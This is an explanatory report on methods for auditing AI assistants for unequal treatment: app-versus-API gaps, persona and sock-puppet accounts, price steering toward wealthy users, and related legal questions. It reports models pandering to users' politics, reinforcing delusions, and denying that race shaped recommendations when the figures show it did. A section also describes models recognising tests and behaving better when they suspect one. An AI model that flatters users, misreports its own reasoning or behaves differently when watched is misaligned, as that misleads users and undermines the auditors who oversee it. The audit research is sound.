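In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) compared answers from the API with answers from the accounts of 800 real users, half using ChatGPT and half using Gemini. They recruited equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men in the United States. Participants pasted 13 questions into their accounts, each in a new chat, and copied the answers into a survey. Nine questions asked for five recommendations each, such as restaurants, credit cards or companies the user might like. Two came from a medical exam, and two asked whether an action was ethical.

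The researchers also sent the questions to the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, through the API with no information about a user. When asked for companies, the models recommended Tesla 93% of the time through the API and 35% of the time in the participants' accounts. For Patagonia, the figures were 91% and 37%. Recommendations were more varied in the participants' accounts for all nine questions.

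The researchers then tried to reproduce this variety through the API with three kinds of simulated user:

- A *history* user had a random conversation from WildChat, a public collection of real chats, placed before the question.
- A *retrieval* user had a WildChat conversation on a topic close to the question.
- A *profile* user had a written description, which might combine a mayor working on public health with a retired person who has eight grandchildren.

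Real users got more varied recommendations than the history and retrieval users, but the profile users tended to get the most variety. A likely reason is that a profile puts several vivid facts directly above the question, while a real account may contain nothing relevant to it. An audit that pastes in profiles could therefore exaggerate how much an assistant adapts to its users.

Personalisation is only one possible explanation for the difference between the API and the field. The apps have their own instructions, and participants asked from different places at different times. The participants had no twin controls, so the study cannot separate the effect of their personal data from these other differences. The survey may also have increased personalisation, because it told ChatGPT users to switch memory on and invited them to fill in their custom instructions before they began.

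The study also does not show whether either assistant treated Black and white users, or men and women, differently. Wang and colleagues recruited evenly by race and gender but did not report results by group. If an assistant recommended Tesla to 35% of users, it could have done so for 35% of each race, or for 20% of one and 50% of the other. Recommendations can therefore vary more from user to user without differing more between groups.

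Unrelated personal details can affect factual answers too. The researchers gave ten simulated users of each kind 514 exam questions through the API. For 23% of the questions, GPT-4o mini gave at least one user with a history an answer that never appeared in ten runs without a history. Scores varied between simulated users by about as much as between the first and fifth models on a public leaderboard, a difference of 3.7 percentage points. An auditor therefore cannot assume that the API can safely replace the app, even when a question has only one right answer.

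Half of the 1,606 people who began the survey did not finish. Some were reluctant to log in to a chatbot account, and others found the chatbots slow. If one group in an audit drops out more often than another, the remaining participants may no longer be comparable. The researchers also checked 50 of the chat links that participants had submitted. Fifteen did not work and three led to the wrong question. Of the other 32, one had the wrong content and four contained earlier conversation, although participants had been told to start afresh.

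### The same model in the app and the API

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) found differences between the app and the API even without stored information about the user. The study tested whether ChatGPT encourages delusions and conspiracy theories. Another model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user who opened with one of 14 messages, such as one about secrecy in vaccine contracts, and continued for 20 turns. The researchers ran each opening with both GPT-4o and GPT-5, in the app and through the API, for a total of 56 conversations.

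In the app, research assistants copied each message by hand, using temporary chats so that one conversation could not influence the next. For the API, the researchers chose two *endpoints* (addresses at which a program reaches a model) that OpenAI offers for evaluating the models in ChatGPT. Two research assistants then marked harmful behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, and helpful ones, such as suggesting professional help, and rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3.

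| Average score per turn | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, app | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful behaviours | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Helpful behaviours | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |

GPT-4o behaved much worse through the API, where its score for referring users to help was about a fortieth of its score in the app. GPT-5 did slightly better through the API, but with only 14 conversations on each side, this could be chance. GPT-5 was less harmful than GPT-4o on both routes, by a factor of about 6.5 through the API and about 3.3 in the app. An API audit of two personas could similarly identify which one the assistant treats worse but badly misestimate the size of the gap.

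The researchers list possible reasons for the difference between the app and the API. The app may give the model different instructions, tools or safety filters, or it may use a version that was trained differently or compressed. OpenAI had also announced that ChatGPT might pass sensitive conversations to another model, but Kirgis and colleagues found no indication that the API did this.

The API results also changed over time. The researchers ran their API tests in early October 2025, using the same 14 openings and model judge as in tests that one of them had published in mid-August. In August, GPT-5's endpoint scored roughly ten times higher for harmful behaviour than for helpful behaviour. By October, it scored higher for helpful behaviour by a similar factor. GPT-4o's scores were about the same on both dates, which makes it less likely that a change in the testing procedure caused GPT-5's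 reversal.

The endpoint's name, gpt-5-chat-latest, stayed the same throughout, but OpenAI describes it as pointing to whichever version of GPT-5 ChatGPT currently uses, so the model behind the name can change without notice. An auditor who tested wealthy personas in August and poor ones in October could have mistaken the effects of a model update for discrimination.

### Personas that reveal themselves in conversation

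A pasted profile cannot imitate the way users often reveal who they are over the course of a conversation. *AI Pandering* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2026) used a DeepSeek model to play politically engaged users in conversations with ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. The study combined five political positions, from extreme left to extreme right, with three tones, such as curious or confrontational, and repeated each combination 100 times. The personas argued about immigration, elections and vaccines without naming their ideology.

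*AI Pandering* reports that the assistants moved towards the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations. They also recommended different news sources to different personas. The researchers ended each conversation with a fixed set of factual questions. One was whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election. ChatGPT answered with a clear "no" about 60% to 70% of the time for extreme conservatives, and more than 85% of the time for centrists and liberals.

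The effect depended heavily on the question. When the researchers asked whether vaccines do more harm than good, ChatGPT almost always said no, whatever the user's politics. They also asked for restaurants and looked up each one's price level. ChatGPT suggested slightly more expensive ones to conservatives, but the average price levels differed by less than a tenth of a point on a four-point scale, with wide margins of error. The difference was clearer for health food, which ChatGPT recommended most to extreme liberals. An audit limited to vaccines or restaurant prices would have missed most of the adaptation.

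Bisbee and colleagues consider their estimates an upper bound, because their personas expressed political views more clearly and consistently than most people do. They therefore looked for the effect in about 838,000 real conversations from WildChat. ChatGPT tended to adopt users' political vocabulary, such as "illegal immigrant" or "undocumented worker", even when the researchers compared users discussing the same topic. But it is rarely possible to tell from a real chat who wrote it. After examining several hundred thousand conversations, the researchers had found only three users who called themselves conservative and 39 who called themselves liberal.

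The conservative and liberal personas made different arguments, so they are not matched pairs. Their conversations differed in almost every sentence before the final questions. The experiment shows that ChatGPT responds to what a user has argued, but not that it would treat two users differently if they behaved alike and it classified only one as conservative.

### Accounts run by AI agents

Morosini and colleagues designed an audit that separates a user's behaviour from the information the platform has about them. They tested X's feed, but their design could apply to an assistant. AI agents based on GPT-4o operated accounts for 14 personas. Each agent read the posts it was shown and decided whether to like a post, follow its author, read the replies or move on.

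All the accounts for one persona had the same instructions, so they would react to the same post in the same way. The researchers then changed one detail that X could see. They signalled age with the birth date on the account, gender with the display name, and location with the internet address. They were measuring

Δ = E[*Y* | *S* = *s*₁, *π*] − E[*Y* | *S* = *s*₀, *π*]

Here *Y* is an outcome, such as the share of political posts in the feed. *S* is the visible detail, such as an age of 55 (*s*₁) or 25 (*s*₀), and *π* is the persona's behaviour, which stays fixed. E is the average over many accounts. Bisbee and colleagues instead changed *π* when they switched from a liberal to a conservative persona.

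When the researchers averaged over all the personas, they found almost no effect of age, gender or location. Two of 18 estimates were statistically significant at the usual threshold, and neither was after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. When they examined each persona separately, 26 of 252 estimates were significant, about twice as many as chance would produce. The same change could increase political content for one persona and reduce it for another, so the effects cancelled out in the average. The researchers call this part of the analysis exploratory because each persona had few accounts, but the results are still a good reason to check for gaps within each type of persona before concluding that there are none.

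The experiment also shows that sock puppet accounts can be hard to create and keep active. The researchers planned 1,120 accounts, but many failed X's verification checks and only 826 went into use. The median account was active for 12 of the 24 days. To avoid detection, the researchers created accounts gradually, added human-like pauses and gave each account a residential internet address in the right state. They then checked that accounts had stayed active for about the same length of time in every condition. Without that check, an auditor could mistake different blocking rates for a difference in how the platform treated people.

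An assistant's memory would add another difficulty. If the agents for Jabari and Jake react to what the assistant tells them, their conversations will gradually diverge, even with the same instructions. This divergence is part of the name's effect if it began because the assistant treated the two names differently, but random variation in wording can cause it too. Auditors need several accounts per persona to distinguish these causes.

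### Running live accounts

It can be hard to get a persona into an assistant's memory. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, opened three new ChatGPT accounts to compare Republican, Democratic and neutral users. They first repeated statements such as "I support DEI programs" up to ten times, but ChatGPT stored nothing. When they then discussed each subject at length, ChatGPT saved the Democratic persona's view on abortion after eight messages, and its views on diversity programmes and gun control after one each. It saved nothing from the Republican persona's 11 messages about gun rights.

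The researchers had to keep talking until the memories appeared, so their two personas had histories of different lengths. In a matched pair, both personas should send the same number of messages on the same schedule, whatever the assistant stores. If it stores one persona's cue and not the other's, the auditor should record that difference as a result, because real users would experience it too.

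For the flight audit, a workable procedure has six steps.

1. **Create the accounts together.** Open them over the same few days, with the same plan, country, type of device and settings. Then assign personas to accounts at random, so that hidden differences, such as the version of the product each account receives, don't line up with race or wealth.
2. **Age them in parallel.** Send the same filler chats to Jabari's and Jake's accounts on the same days, and introduce the cue at the same point. Wait until the memory has had time to update, then save whatever the product shows of it.
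3. **Isolate the memory.** Give each account its own browser profile and inbox, and start each test in a new chat. Every test request becomes part of the account's history, so send only a few from each account. Temporary chats would avoid this, but as Kirgis and colleagues note of their own tests, they leave out the effect of memory.
4. **Synchronise the requests.** Send the flight request from both personas and a twin control within the same minute, from the same region. Vary the order in which they go out.
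5. **Log the conditions.** Record the time, the model name on the screen, the app version, the plan and the settings. Save the full answer with its links, and note whether the assistant searched the web.
6. **Retest after updates.** Repeat a small set of requests every week from accounts with no cue. If their answers shift, or the provider announces a new version, analyse the results before and after that date separately and run the main comparison again.

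The flight audit would need 360 live accounts, five for each of the 72 personas. At $20 a month per subscription, they would cost $7,200 a month, not counting the work of operating them. An auditor who can't afford this should test fewer cues rather than use one account per persona.

### When the assistant suspects a test

Evaluations from 2025 and 2026 found that advanced models often recognise artificial scenarios and sometimes mention in their written reasoning that they may be in a test. In some experiments, models behaved better when they suspected a test. Most of this research concerns deception and dangerous actions. It does not show that an assistant would recommend different flights if it suspected an audit, but auditors should take the possibility seriously.

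If an assistant behaves differently when a prompt looks like a test, the effect on an audit depends on whether both personas seem equally artificial. If both look like tests and the assistant takes more care to treat everyone alike, the audit will underestimate the gap that real users face. If only one does, the change in behaviour could create a gap. For example, "I'm a Black man. What is the cheapest flight to Chicago?" looks more like a fairness benchmark question than the same flight request from a user with an investment statement in their inbox.

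Auditors can reduce the risk that the assistant recognises the test by using ordinary requests, giving accounts a plausible history and avoiding bursts of identical questions. If the product displays the model's reasoning, they can search it for mentions of a test, though a model may change its behaviour in response to a suspected test without mentioning it there. They can also run a small field audit with real users. If sock puppets show no gap but real users with similar histories do, the assistant may be reacting to the artificial accounts, or the personas may lack something that real users have.

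The provider's software can also recognise test accounts without the model's involvement, for instance by their internet addresses or typing speed. It will usually block them, but a company could in principle treat them better instead, as Volkswagen did when it programmed diesel cars to reduce emissions during laboratory tests. Real users' accounts would be much harder to single out.

### Terms of service and the law

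Sock-puppet audits often break a provider's terms of service. OpenAI's terms, for example, have required accurate registration details and forbidden automated extraction of answers. A provider can close the accounts involved and may be able to sue for breach of contract. In the United States, researchers also worried for years that they might be committing a crime, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, forbids access to a computer without authorisation.

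Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson, two of Hannak's co-authors, were among the researchers who challenged that law in 2016 so they could create fictitious accounts on job sites to test for discrimination. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court in Washington ruled that breaking a website's terms of service does not by itself violate the hacking law, and dismissed the case because the researchers no longer faced prosecution for their plans. Morosini and colleagues cite the case as having allowed researchers to violate platforms' terms, but the ruling covered only criminal liability under one law. It did not stop companies from enforcing their contracts, and it does not bind other courts.

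The risk of prosecution has since fallen further. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the hacking law narrowly, though it left open whether a contract could define the limits of authorised access. The Justice Department said in 2022 that creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites was not enough on its own to justify federal charges. Bypassing a technical block is riskier than giving a false name. Other countries have their own laws.

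American housing law offers testers much stronger support. In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), a Black tester asked about flats and was told none were available, while a white tester was told there were vacancies. The Supreme Court held that the Black tester could sue, even though she had never intended to rent, because the Fair Housing Act gives everyone a right to truthful information about available housing. The white tester was told the truth and could not sue on that basis. The decision might help a human tester whom an assistant misinformed about housing because of race. It is much less clear that it would help an auditor whose invented personas received different answers, since no real person was misinformed.

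The European Union's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request a company's internal data to study systemic risks, which include harm to the right to non-discrimination. This rule covers only online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, which requires at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. An assistant therefore falls under it only if the Commission designates the assistant or its search service. Internal data could show how answers vary across real users, but researchers would still need a lawful way to learn those users' race or income.

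Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed a broader solution in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Companies would promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts, provided the researchers test in good faith and follow agreed rules. The promise about accounts matters most for a paired audit, which can lose months of work if a provider closes one persona's accounts. However, researchers might have to identify themselves beforehand to qualify, and the provider could then recognise their test accounts.

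### Protecting other people

Asking an assistant for flight recommendations has little effect on other people, but audits become more intrusive when personas do more than ask for advice. Employers spent time reading Bertrand and Mullainathan's invented résumés, and hotels held rooms that Hannak and colleagues never intended to use. An assistant that can book tickets or write to landlords could cause the same problems much faster. Auditors should stop before the booking or message unless they need to test that step, and should cancel promptly if they go further.

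Morosini and colleagues chose not to have their agents write posts on X, to limit the agents' effect on other users. But the agents liked about 14,000 posts in the weeks around a presidential election, and likes can influence what a platform shows to other people. An assistant audit can have a similar side effect if the provider trains future models on the personas' chats. Auditors can usually avoid this by opting out of training on every account.

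Field audits create risks for participants. An answer copied from a real account may contain a name, a home town or a health problem. Wang and colleagues offered ChatGPT users an extra $0.40 if they chose to share their stored memories, and released only anonymised data. Auditors should also let participants remove private passages before submitting an answer, and explain how to restore any settings they changed for the study.

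## Measuring prices, figures and recommended options in answers

Suppose an assistant answers the flight request with "I'd take the 9:40 nonstop at $214. There's also a one-stop for about $130, but bags cost extra." The auditor has to decide whether the assistant recommended one flight or two, and whether "about $130" counts as a price. On a shopping site, the auditor could copy the prices straight from the page.

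### Turning an answer into data

The auditor should set the rules for recording answers before reading any. For each option, it is useful to record the name, the seller, the stated price and its unit, the position in the answer, the quality tier (such as economy or business class), and whether the assistant recommended the option or only mentioned it. If the user asked for a figure, such as a salary to request, and the assistant gave a range, the auditor can record both ends. The data should also include answers with no recommendation, because an assistant might decline to help one group more often.

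A language model can fill in these records as long as it sees only the answer. If it also saw the persona, its associations with race or wealth could affect how it read the text. Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat*, had two models read every answer and counted a brand only if both judged that the answer recommended it. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, tested their extraction model against labels that people had agreed on. However, their comparison treated "Apple iPhone 14" and "iPhone 14" as different products, which made answers look less alike than they were. Matching each product to a catalogue number would avoid this.

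The simplest outcome is the average price of the recommended options. It can be higher for wealthy users because they get a better tier, or because they get more expensive options within the same tier. The auditor can split the gap into these two parts:

gap = Σₖ (*w*ₖᴴ − *w*ₖᴸ) × *p̄*ₖ + Σₖ *w̄*ₖ × (*p*ₖᴴ − *p*ₖᴸ)

Here *w*ₖ is the share of recommendations in tier *k* and *p*ₖ is their average price. H and L stand for high-wealth and low-wealth users, and a bar means the average of the two groups. Suppose the assistant recommends business class to high-wealth users 30% of the time and to low-wealth users 10% of the time, at an average fare of $600 for both groups. In economy, the average fare is $160 for high-wealth users and $140 for low-wealth users. The overall averages are then $292 and $186. Of the $106 gap, $90 comes from the mix of cabins and $16 from more expensive economy seats.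 High-wealth users might well prefer business class, but the $16 is harder to defend unless their economy seats were better in some other way.

An average price also ignores the order of the recommendations, so the auditor should record the price of the first one separately. The ranking measures from audits of shopping sites work on longer lists.

### Separating the assistant's choice from the seller's price

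If one persona gets a $240 flight and the other a $180 flight, the assistant may have picked a more expensive flight or the airline may have changed its fare. In a simulation, the auditor can rule out a fare change by giving every persona the same catalogue at the same prices. Any price difference must then come from the assistant's choice.

A live product has no fixed catalogue. The auditor can instead look up each recommended item at the same moment in a clean browser, which gives a reference price, and then split the gap:

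gap in stated price = gap in reference price + gap in (stated price − reference price)

Suppose the $240 flight costs $230 in the clean browser, and the $180 flight still costs $180. Steering accounts for $50 of the $60 gap. The other $10 is either price discrimination by the seller or a mistake by the assistant, and the auditor can tell which by opening the seller's page from the persona's own account.

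This check becomes more important as sellers move into AI assistants. PhocusWire reports that OpenAI is shifting its Instant Checkout feature into apps inside ChatGPT, where Expedia, Booking.com and Skyscanner already have apps. A seller that handles the purchase there could itself vary the price.

### A wealth audit with a fixed catalogue

Priyanshu and colleagues built catalogues of 200 flights from Denver to Chicago ($91 to $883), 200 health-insurance plans in one Colorado ZIP code ($85 to $1,350 a month) and 200 doctoral programmes in computer science. The programmes ranged from paying the student $20,000 a year to costing $61,000.

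The 32 personas, all named Alex, covered every combination of five two-level attributes: finances, employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Half were wealthy and half were struggling financially, and each wealthy persona had a struggling counterpart that matched it on the other four attributes.

Each persona made four kinds of request, such as "Find me a flight", "Find the cheapest", "Most comfortable" and "Under $200". The researchers paired each request with five neutral opening remarks, such as "I'm planning ahead for next year", giving 20 versions. The model acted as an agent, using software tools over several steps to search the catalogue, ten results at a time, and submit five recommendations.

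The 14 access conditions varied what the agent could learn about Alex:

- In one, it learned nothing.
- In another, the whole profile appeared in its instructions.
- In six, it could look up attributes with a tool, which either gave access to all five or withheld one.
- In the last six, it had an inbox of ten emails and could open none, two, four, six, eight or all of them.

With 13 models, this came to about 325,000 runs. The researchers averaged the price of the five recommendations in each run, then averaged each persona's 20 runs. The gap is

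Δ = average for the 16 wealthy personas − average for the 16 low-income personas

The table shows the gaps when agents could look up all five attributes, along with the flight gap when the tool withheld finances.

| Model | Flights | Flights, finances withheld | Insurance, per month | Doctoral programmes, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $4 | $284 | $3,467 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $176 | $1 | $151 | $2,406 |
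| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $141 | −$2 | $158 | $2,322 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $17 | $217 | dropped |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $145 | −$4 | dropped | dropped |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | $112 | $8 | dropped | dropped |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | −$1 | $122 | $763 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | −$11 | $191 | $1,061 |
| GPT-5-mini | $74 | $9 | $124 | $2,647 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | −$2 | $56 | $1,622 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | $141 | $10 | $133 | $3,827 |
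| Qwen3.5-9B | $138 | −$5 | $195 | $2,872 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | $14 | $6 | $17 | −$2,056 |

Eight of the 13 models recommended significantly more expensive options to wealthy personas in every domain with usable results. Greater capability did not prevent this, since the smallest GPT and Qwen models had the smallest price gaps for flights in their families. Of these two, Qwen3.5-2B looked up the user's finances in only 30% of runs, while GPT-5-nano did so in 87% but hardly changed its flight recommendations. An auditor who logs what an assistant opens can therefore tell whether it never retrieved the financial cue or retrieved it and made little use of it.

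Models from different companies also tended to favour the same personas. Across the wealthy personas alone, the prices that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended had a correlation of 0.84, so a user who switched assistants might get much the same treatment.

### Who moves away from the baseline

The gap could come from changes in either group's recommendations or in both, so Priyanshu and colleagues compared each group with the runs in which the agent had no information about the user. On average, giving the agent this information raised the price of the recommended flights by $85 for wealthy personas and lowered it by $51 for low-income personas. For insurance, the price rose by $172 for wealthy personas and fell by $14 for low-income personas.

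Dollar figures can exaggerate this kind of asymmetry. Prices at the top of a catalogue lie further apart, so moving up ten places changes the price more than moving down ten. The researchers repeated the comparison using each option's percentile rank by price. Wealthy personas then accounted for 70% of the total movement in flights and 96% in insurance, slightly more than in dollars. In doctoral programmes, low-income personas moved further instead, towards cheaper programmes.

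The baseline has only about 200 runs per domain, so the $14 fall in insurance prices for low-income personas could be chance. The price rise for wealthy personas is much clearer. When the request was "Find me a flight", prices for wealthy personas rose by 36 percentile points, while those for low-income personas fell by about two. Whether that is bad for wealthy users depends on what they wanted, which we cannot tell from this request.

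### Asking for the cheapest fare

The request for the cheapest flight removes that doubt. The $336 and $128 averages for Gemini 2.5 Flash come from these runs, and their $208 gap is larger than the model's overall flight gap. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8 followed the instruction much better, with gaps of $21 and $20. Opus had the largest flight gap of any model across all requests, so an audit without a "cheapest" request would not have shown how much a clear instruction reduced it.

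The $208 is a difference between two groups, but the paper's discussion section describes it as the amount by which the recommendation exceeded the cheapest option. The cheapest flight in the catalogue cost $91, and every run had to produce five flights, so even a perfect answer would probably have averaged more than $91.

The average price of five flights could also be higher for a wealthy user for a harmless reason, such as an agent listing the $91 flight first and then adding four comfortable alternatives. Priyanshu and colleagues report that in most cases the models instead offered wealthy users the more expensive itinerary without showing that a cheaper one existed, and rarely mentioned weighing cost against anything else.

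A numerical limit narrowed the price gap more than the word "cheapest" did. When users asked for a flight under $200, the gap fell close to zero for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers suspect that models interpret "cheapest" relative to what the user can afford, whereas $200 means the same for everyone. Part of the reduction also comes from the narrower price range, because an agent that obeys the limit can only choose flights between $91 and $200, so the gap cannot exceed $109.

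### Wealth in the inbox

In the email conditions, the agent had no profile, but each inbox held two emails on each attribute. Wealthy and low-income personas received emails with the same subject lines. The email headed "Your Annual Tax Filing" mentioned capital gains of $847,000 for wealthy personas and wages of $31,400 for low-income ones. When agents could see only the subject lines, no model showed a significant gap.

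When agents could open the whole inbox, the flight gap averaged about a third of its size with the profile tool. It was often larger when they could open only two emails. For Claude Opus 4.8, the gap was $248 with two emails and $59 with all ten, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash it was $175 with two and $91 with all ten. Gemini opened the two financial emails in 97% of the two-email runs, so it read little except evidence of wealth. When agents could open more emails, other details may have diluted that evidence.

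The filler chats and emails that make a test account's persona plausible may also shrink the gap between personas, and a real inbox contains far more than ten filler emails. An auditor can vary the amount of filler and report how the gap changes. The test is also weak evidence about subtle inference, because a tax filing with $847,000 in capital gains leaves almost nothing to infer.

### Withholding one attribute at a time

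Withholding financial information reduced the flight gap to between −$11 and $17. Priyanshu and colleagues conclude that blocking this information largely removes the disparity, but their design makes this result almost inevitable. The personas in each pair differed only in their finances, so once the tool withheld those, the agent received identical information about both and the expected gap was zero.

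These runs are more useful as twin controls. They suggest chance alone can produce flight gaps of up to about $17, so the $13 and $14 gaps for GPT-5-nano and Qwen3.5-2B may be noise. The other models' gaps are far larger, all at least $74.

Outside the experiment, people's attributes are correlated. Executives are usually richer than hourly workers, so an assistant that cannot see a user's bank balance could still guess their wealth from their job title. An auditor could test this with the same personas by withholding finances and comparing the executives with the hourly workers. The paper's tables include only the gap between personas with different finances, so they do not show whether blocking financial data would protect real users.

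Withholding other attributes usually left the gap in place and sometimes increased it. Without employment data, the monthly insurance gap rose from $284 to $317 for Claude Opus 4.8 and from $217 to $246 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The largest relative increase Priyanshu and colleagues highlight is for GPT-5.5, but their figures for it are inconsistent. In one passage, they report that the gap rose 40% to $151 when the tool withheld employment or neighbourhood. Their full results list $171 without employment and $131 without neighbourhood. The $151 is the average of these two figures, but a 40% increase from $122 matches only the $171.

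The researchers suggest that agents put more weight on finances when they have less other information. This is plausible, but the gap did not always grow. Without health data, for example, Gemini 2.5 Flash's flight gap fell from $177 to $155.

### How far the result reaches

All the personas, emails and catalogues were synthetic, and each run began with a single request under neutral instructions. The study did not test long conversations or memory built up over months. Its personas were either rich or struggling, which gives a clearer signal than most people's finances would.

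The researchers also called the models through APIs or ran them on their own machines. The News International's *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds* (2026) reports OpenAI's response that the version tested differs from its consumer shopping product. Anthropic and Google did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment. OpenAI's objection limits what the study shows about ChatGPT, but only a test of the shopping product could show whether it treats rich and poor users alike.

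### Invented items and prices

Five cells in the table are empty because Gemini models often recommended options that did not exist. The researchers accepted a run only if all five item codes were in the catalogue and the stated prices fell within the catalogue's range. If fewer than half of a model's completed runs in a domain passed, they left that domain out of the main comparison for that model.

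The gaps from the surviving runs, which the paper's appendix still lists, show why this was sensible. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had a gap of $23,867 a year for doctoral programmes when it could see only email subject lines. These were identical for both groups, so the model had no information about the user's wealth that could explain the gap.

Dropping failed runs can bias the measured gap even when most runs pass. Suppose all of an assistant's runs for low-income users pass, with an average price of $150. For wealthy users, 60% pass and average $200, while the other 40% fail because they recommend invented business-class flights at about $500. The gap is $50 among the passing runs but $170 across all runs, because the average for wealthy users rises to $320 when the failed runs are included. Repeating failed runs until they pass would also hide this difference.

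The auditor should therefore report the failure rate for each group, since a difference in how often the assistant invents offers is itself a finding. To test how much the failures could affect the gap, the auditor can assign every failed run the lowest price in the catalogue, and then the highest. In this example, where catalogue prices range from $91 to $883, the gap could be anything from $6 to $323, so the valid runs alone cannot establish its size.

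If an assistant recommends a real item but misquotes its price, the auditor can use the catalogue price to measure steering and record the misquote as a separate outcome. Checking only that the quoted price lies within the catalogue's range would miss errors such as a $91 flight quoted at $300.

Wrong prices are common on live products. The News International's *Your AI shopping assistant may be quoting prices stores never posted* (2026) describes a test by BeSeenByAI, a company that helps businesses appear in AI answers. The company found no price that an automated reader could see on the pricing pages of 136 brands, then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity what those brands charged. About 78.5% of the answers stated a price anyway. Some of those prices came from review sites and may have been right.

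The company then checked by hand all 38 cases in which the assistants seemed to disagree on a price. Ten involved a wrong number, and six involved a different business with the same name. In 17, the assistants had quoted different plans or billing periods. Four were effectively the same price, and one was the researchers' own error. A script that only compared numbers would have flagged all 38, though fewer than half were mistakes by an assistant. The rates are rough because the company ran the test once and sells services to fix the problem. Still, the hand-check shows why an auditor must record the plan and billing period along with the price.

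### Brands and the noise of each persona

Many requests produce recommendations without prices. Jack and colleagues, who work for a company that advises brands on AI answers, made requests such as "best CRM software" (software for managing customer relationships). Before each request, they described one of ten personas, such as an American solo founder or a German finance manager. The 2,000 runs used GPT-5.4 mini at two levels of reasoning effort and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

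To measure noise, the researchers split each persona's ten runs of a request in half and compared the sets of brands recommended in each half. They then compared the sets for different personas.

| Model | Overlap within a persona | Overlap between personas | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, low effort | 0.47 | 0.35 | −0.12 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, high effort | 0.51 | 0.34 | −0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low effort | 0.42 | 0.22 | −0.20 |

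All three differences were statistically significant. The comparison is slightly uneven because the first column uses sets from five runs and the second uses sets from ten, and more runs turn up more of the rarely recommended brands. Using the same number of runs for both columns would be safer.

Well-known brands were fairly stable, with 20% to 29% changing between personas, compared with up to 75% of mid-market brands. But the researchers did not measure how much mid-market brands change when the same persona repeats the request, so an unknown part of that 75% is noise.

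The noise also depended on the persona. Overlap between repeated runs was 0.65 for an American online retailer and 0.27 for the German finance manager, whose description could lead to German, European or global software. A single twin control for the whole audit would have overestimated the noise for the retailer and underestimated it for the finance manager, so each persona needs its own.

These personas differed in country, job and company size at once, and those facts often matter when choosing software. The study therefore measures personalisation and does not test for discrimination. Its method would also work for a matched pair, but if wealthy users' recommendations vary more from run to run, an overlap score can fall without any consistent preference for expensive brands.

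### Universities, neighbourhoods and the assistant's own explanation

When an assistant recommends places, an auditor can compare a public statistic about them instead of prices. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) asked seven models to recommend universities, and neighbourhoods in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2024. Across about 120,000 requests, the user's race was left out, stated, or implied by dialect or by details such as volunteering for a particular organisation.

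The researchers matched every recommendation to government data and calculated

mean share = (1 / number of recommendations) × Σ (residents or students of the user's race / all residents or students)

Stating a race had a large effect on which neighbourhoods were recommended, except for white users. Someone who added "keep in mind, I am Black" got neighbourhoods with many more Black residents, which may be what they wanted. Implied race had a smaller effect, which was consistently significant when details such as volunteer work implied it, but only sometimes when dialect did. A user who mentions volunteer work has not asked for a neighbourhood chosen by race, and US law forbids estate agents from this kind of steering.

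The researchers then had the user ask, "Did my race influence your recommendations?" When GPT-4o told Black users it had not, the neighbourhoods it had recommended were on average 15.9% Black, compared with 12.5% for users who gave no hint of race. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the figures were 17.8% and 11.3%. Kantharuban and colleagues report that every model's recommendations to non-white users shifted significantly even when the model denied it, with some exceptions. For example, the universities GPT-4o mini recommended were 11.2% Black both for Black users and for users who gave no hint of race.

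When GPT-4o acknowledged that race had played a part, the figure was 35.6%, so its answers to the question were somewhat informative. Models mostly acknowledged this after users had stated their race, when the effect was large and easy to recognise. When race was only implied, they did so at most 7.7% of the time, so auditors should still compare the recommendations when a model denies that race played a part. As with the cue check, they should ask this question only on a duplicate account.

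### A figure the user will act on

Salary advice has no catalogue or market price to check it against, but the user may use the number in a negotiation. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025) asked four models from 2024, including Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, what starting offer to request for a junior or senior job in Denver. The user stated a sex, an ethnicity or a status such as "refugee", and asked for only a single dollar figure.

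The researchers repeated each request 30 times and compared every pair of personas within a category. Of 400 comparisons, 111 were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about 20 at the usual 5% threshold. The models tended to suggest lower figures to women than to men, and to refugees than to expatriates.

The researchers then combined the attributes with the highest averages into one persona and those with the lowest into another. The "male Asian expatriate" got significantly higher figures than the "female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 tests. The researchers chose these combinations for their extreme results, so the comparison shows how far differences can add up rather than what a typical user would experience.

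Asking the assistant for a single number makes the figure easy to extract, but it removes the range, reasons and warnings that a real answer would contain. An assistant might give both users the same range but advise only one of them to start at the top. A better test would let the assistant answer normally and would then extract both ends of the range and the recommended opening figure.

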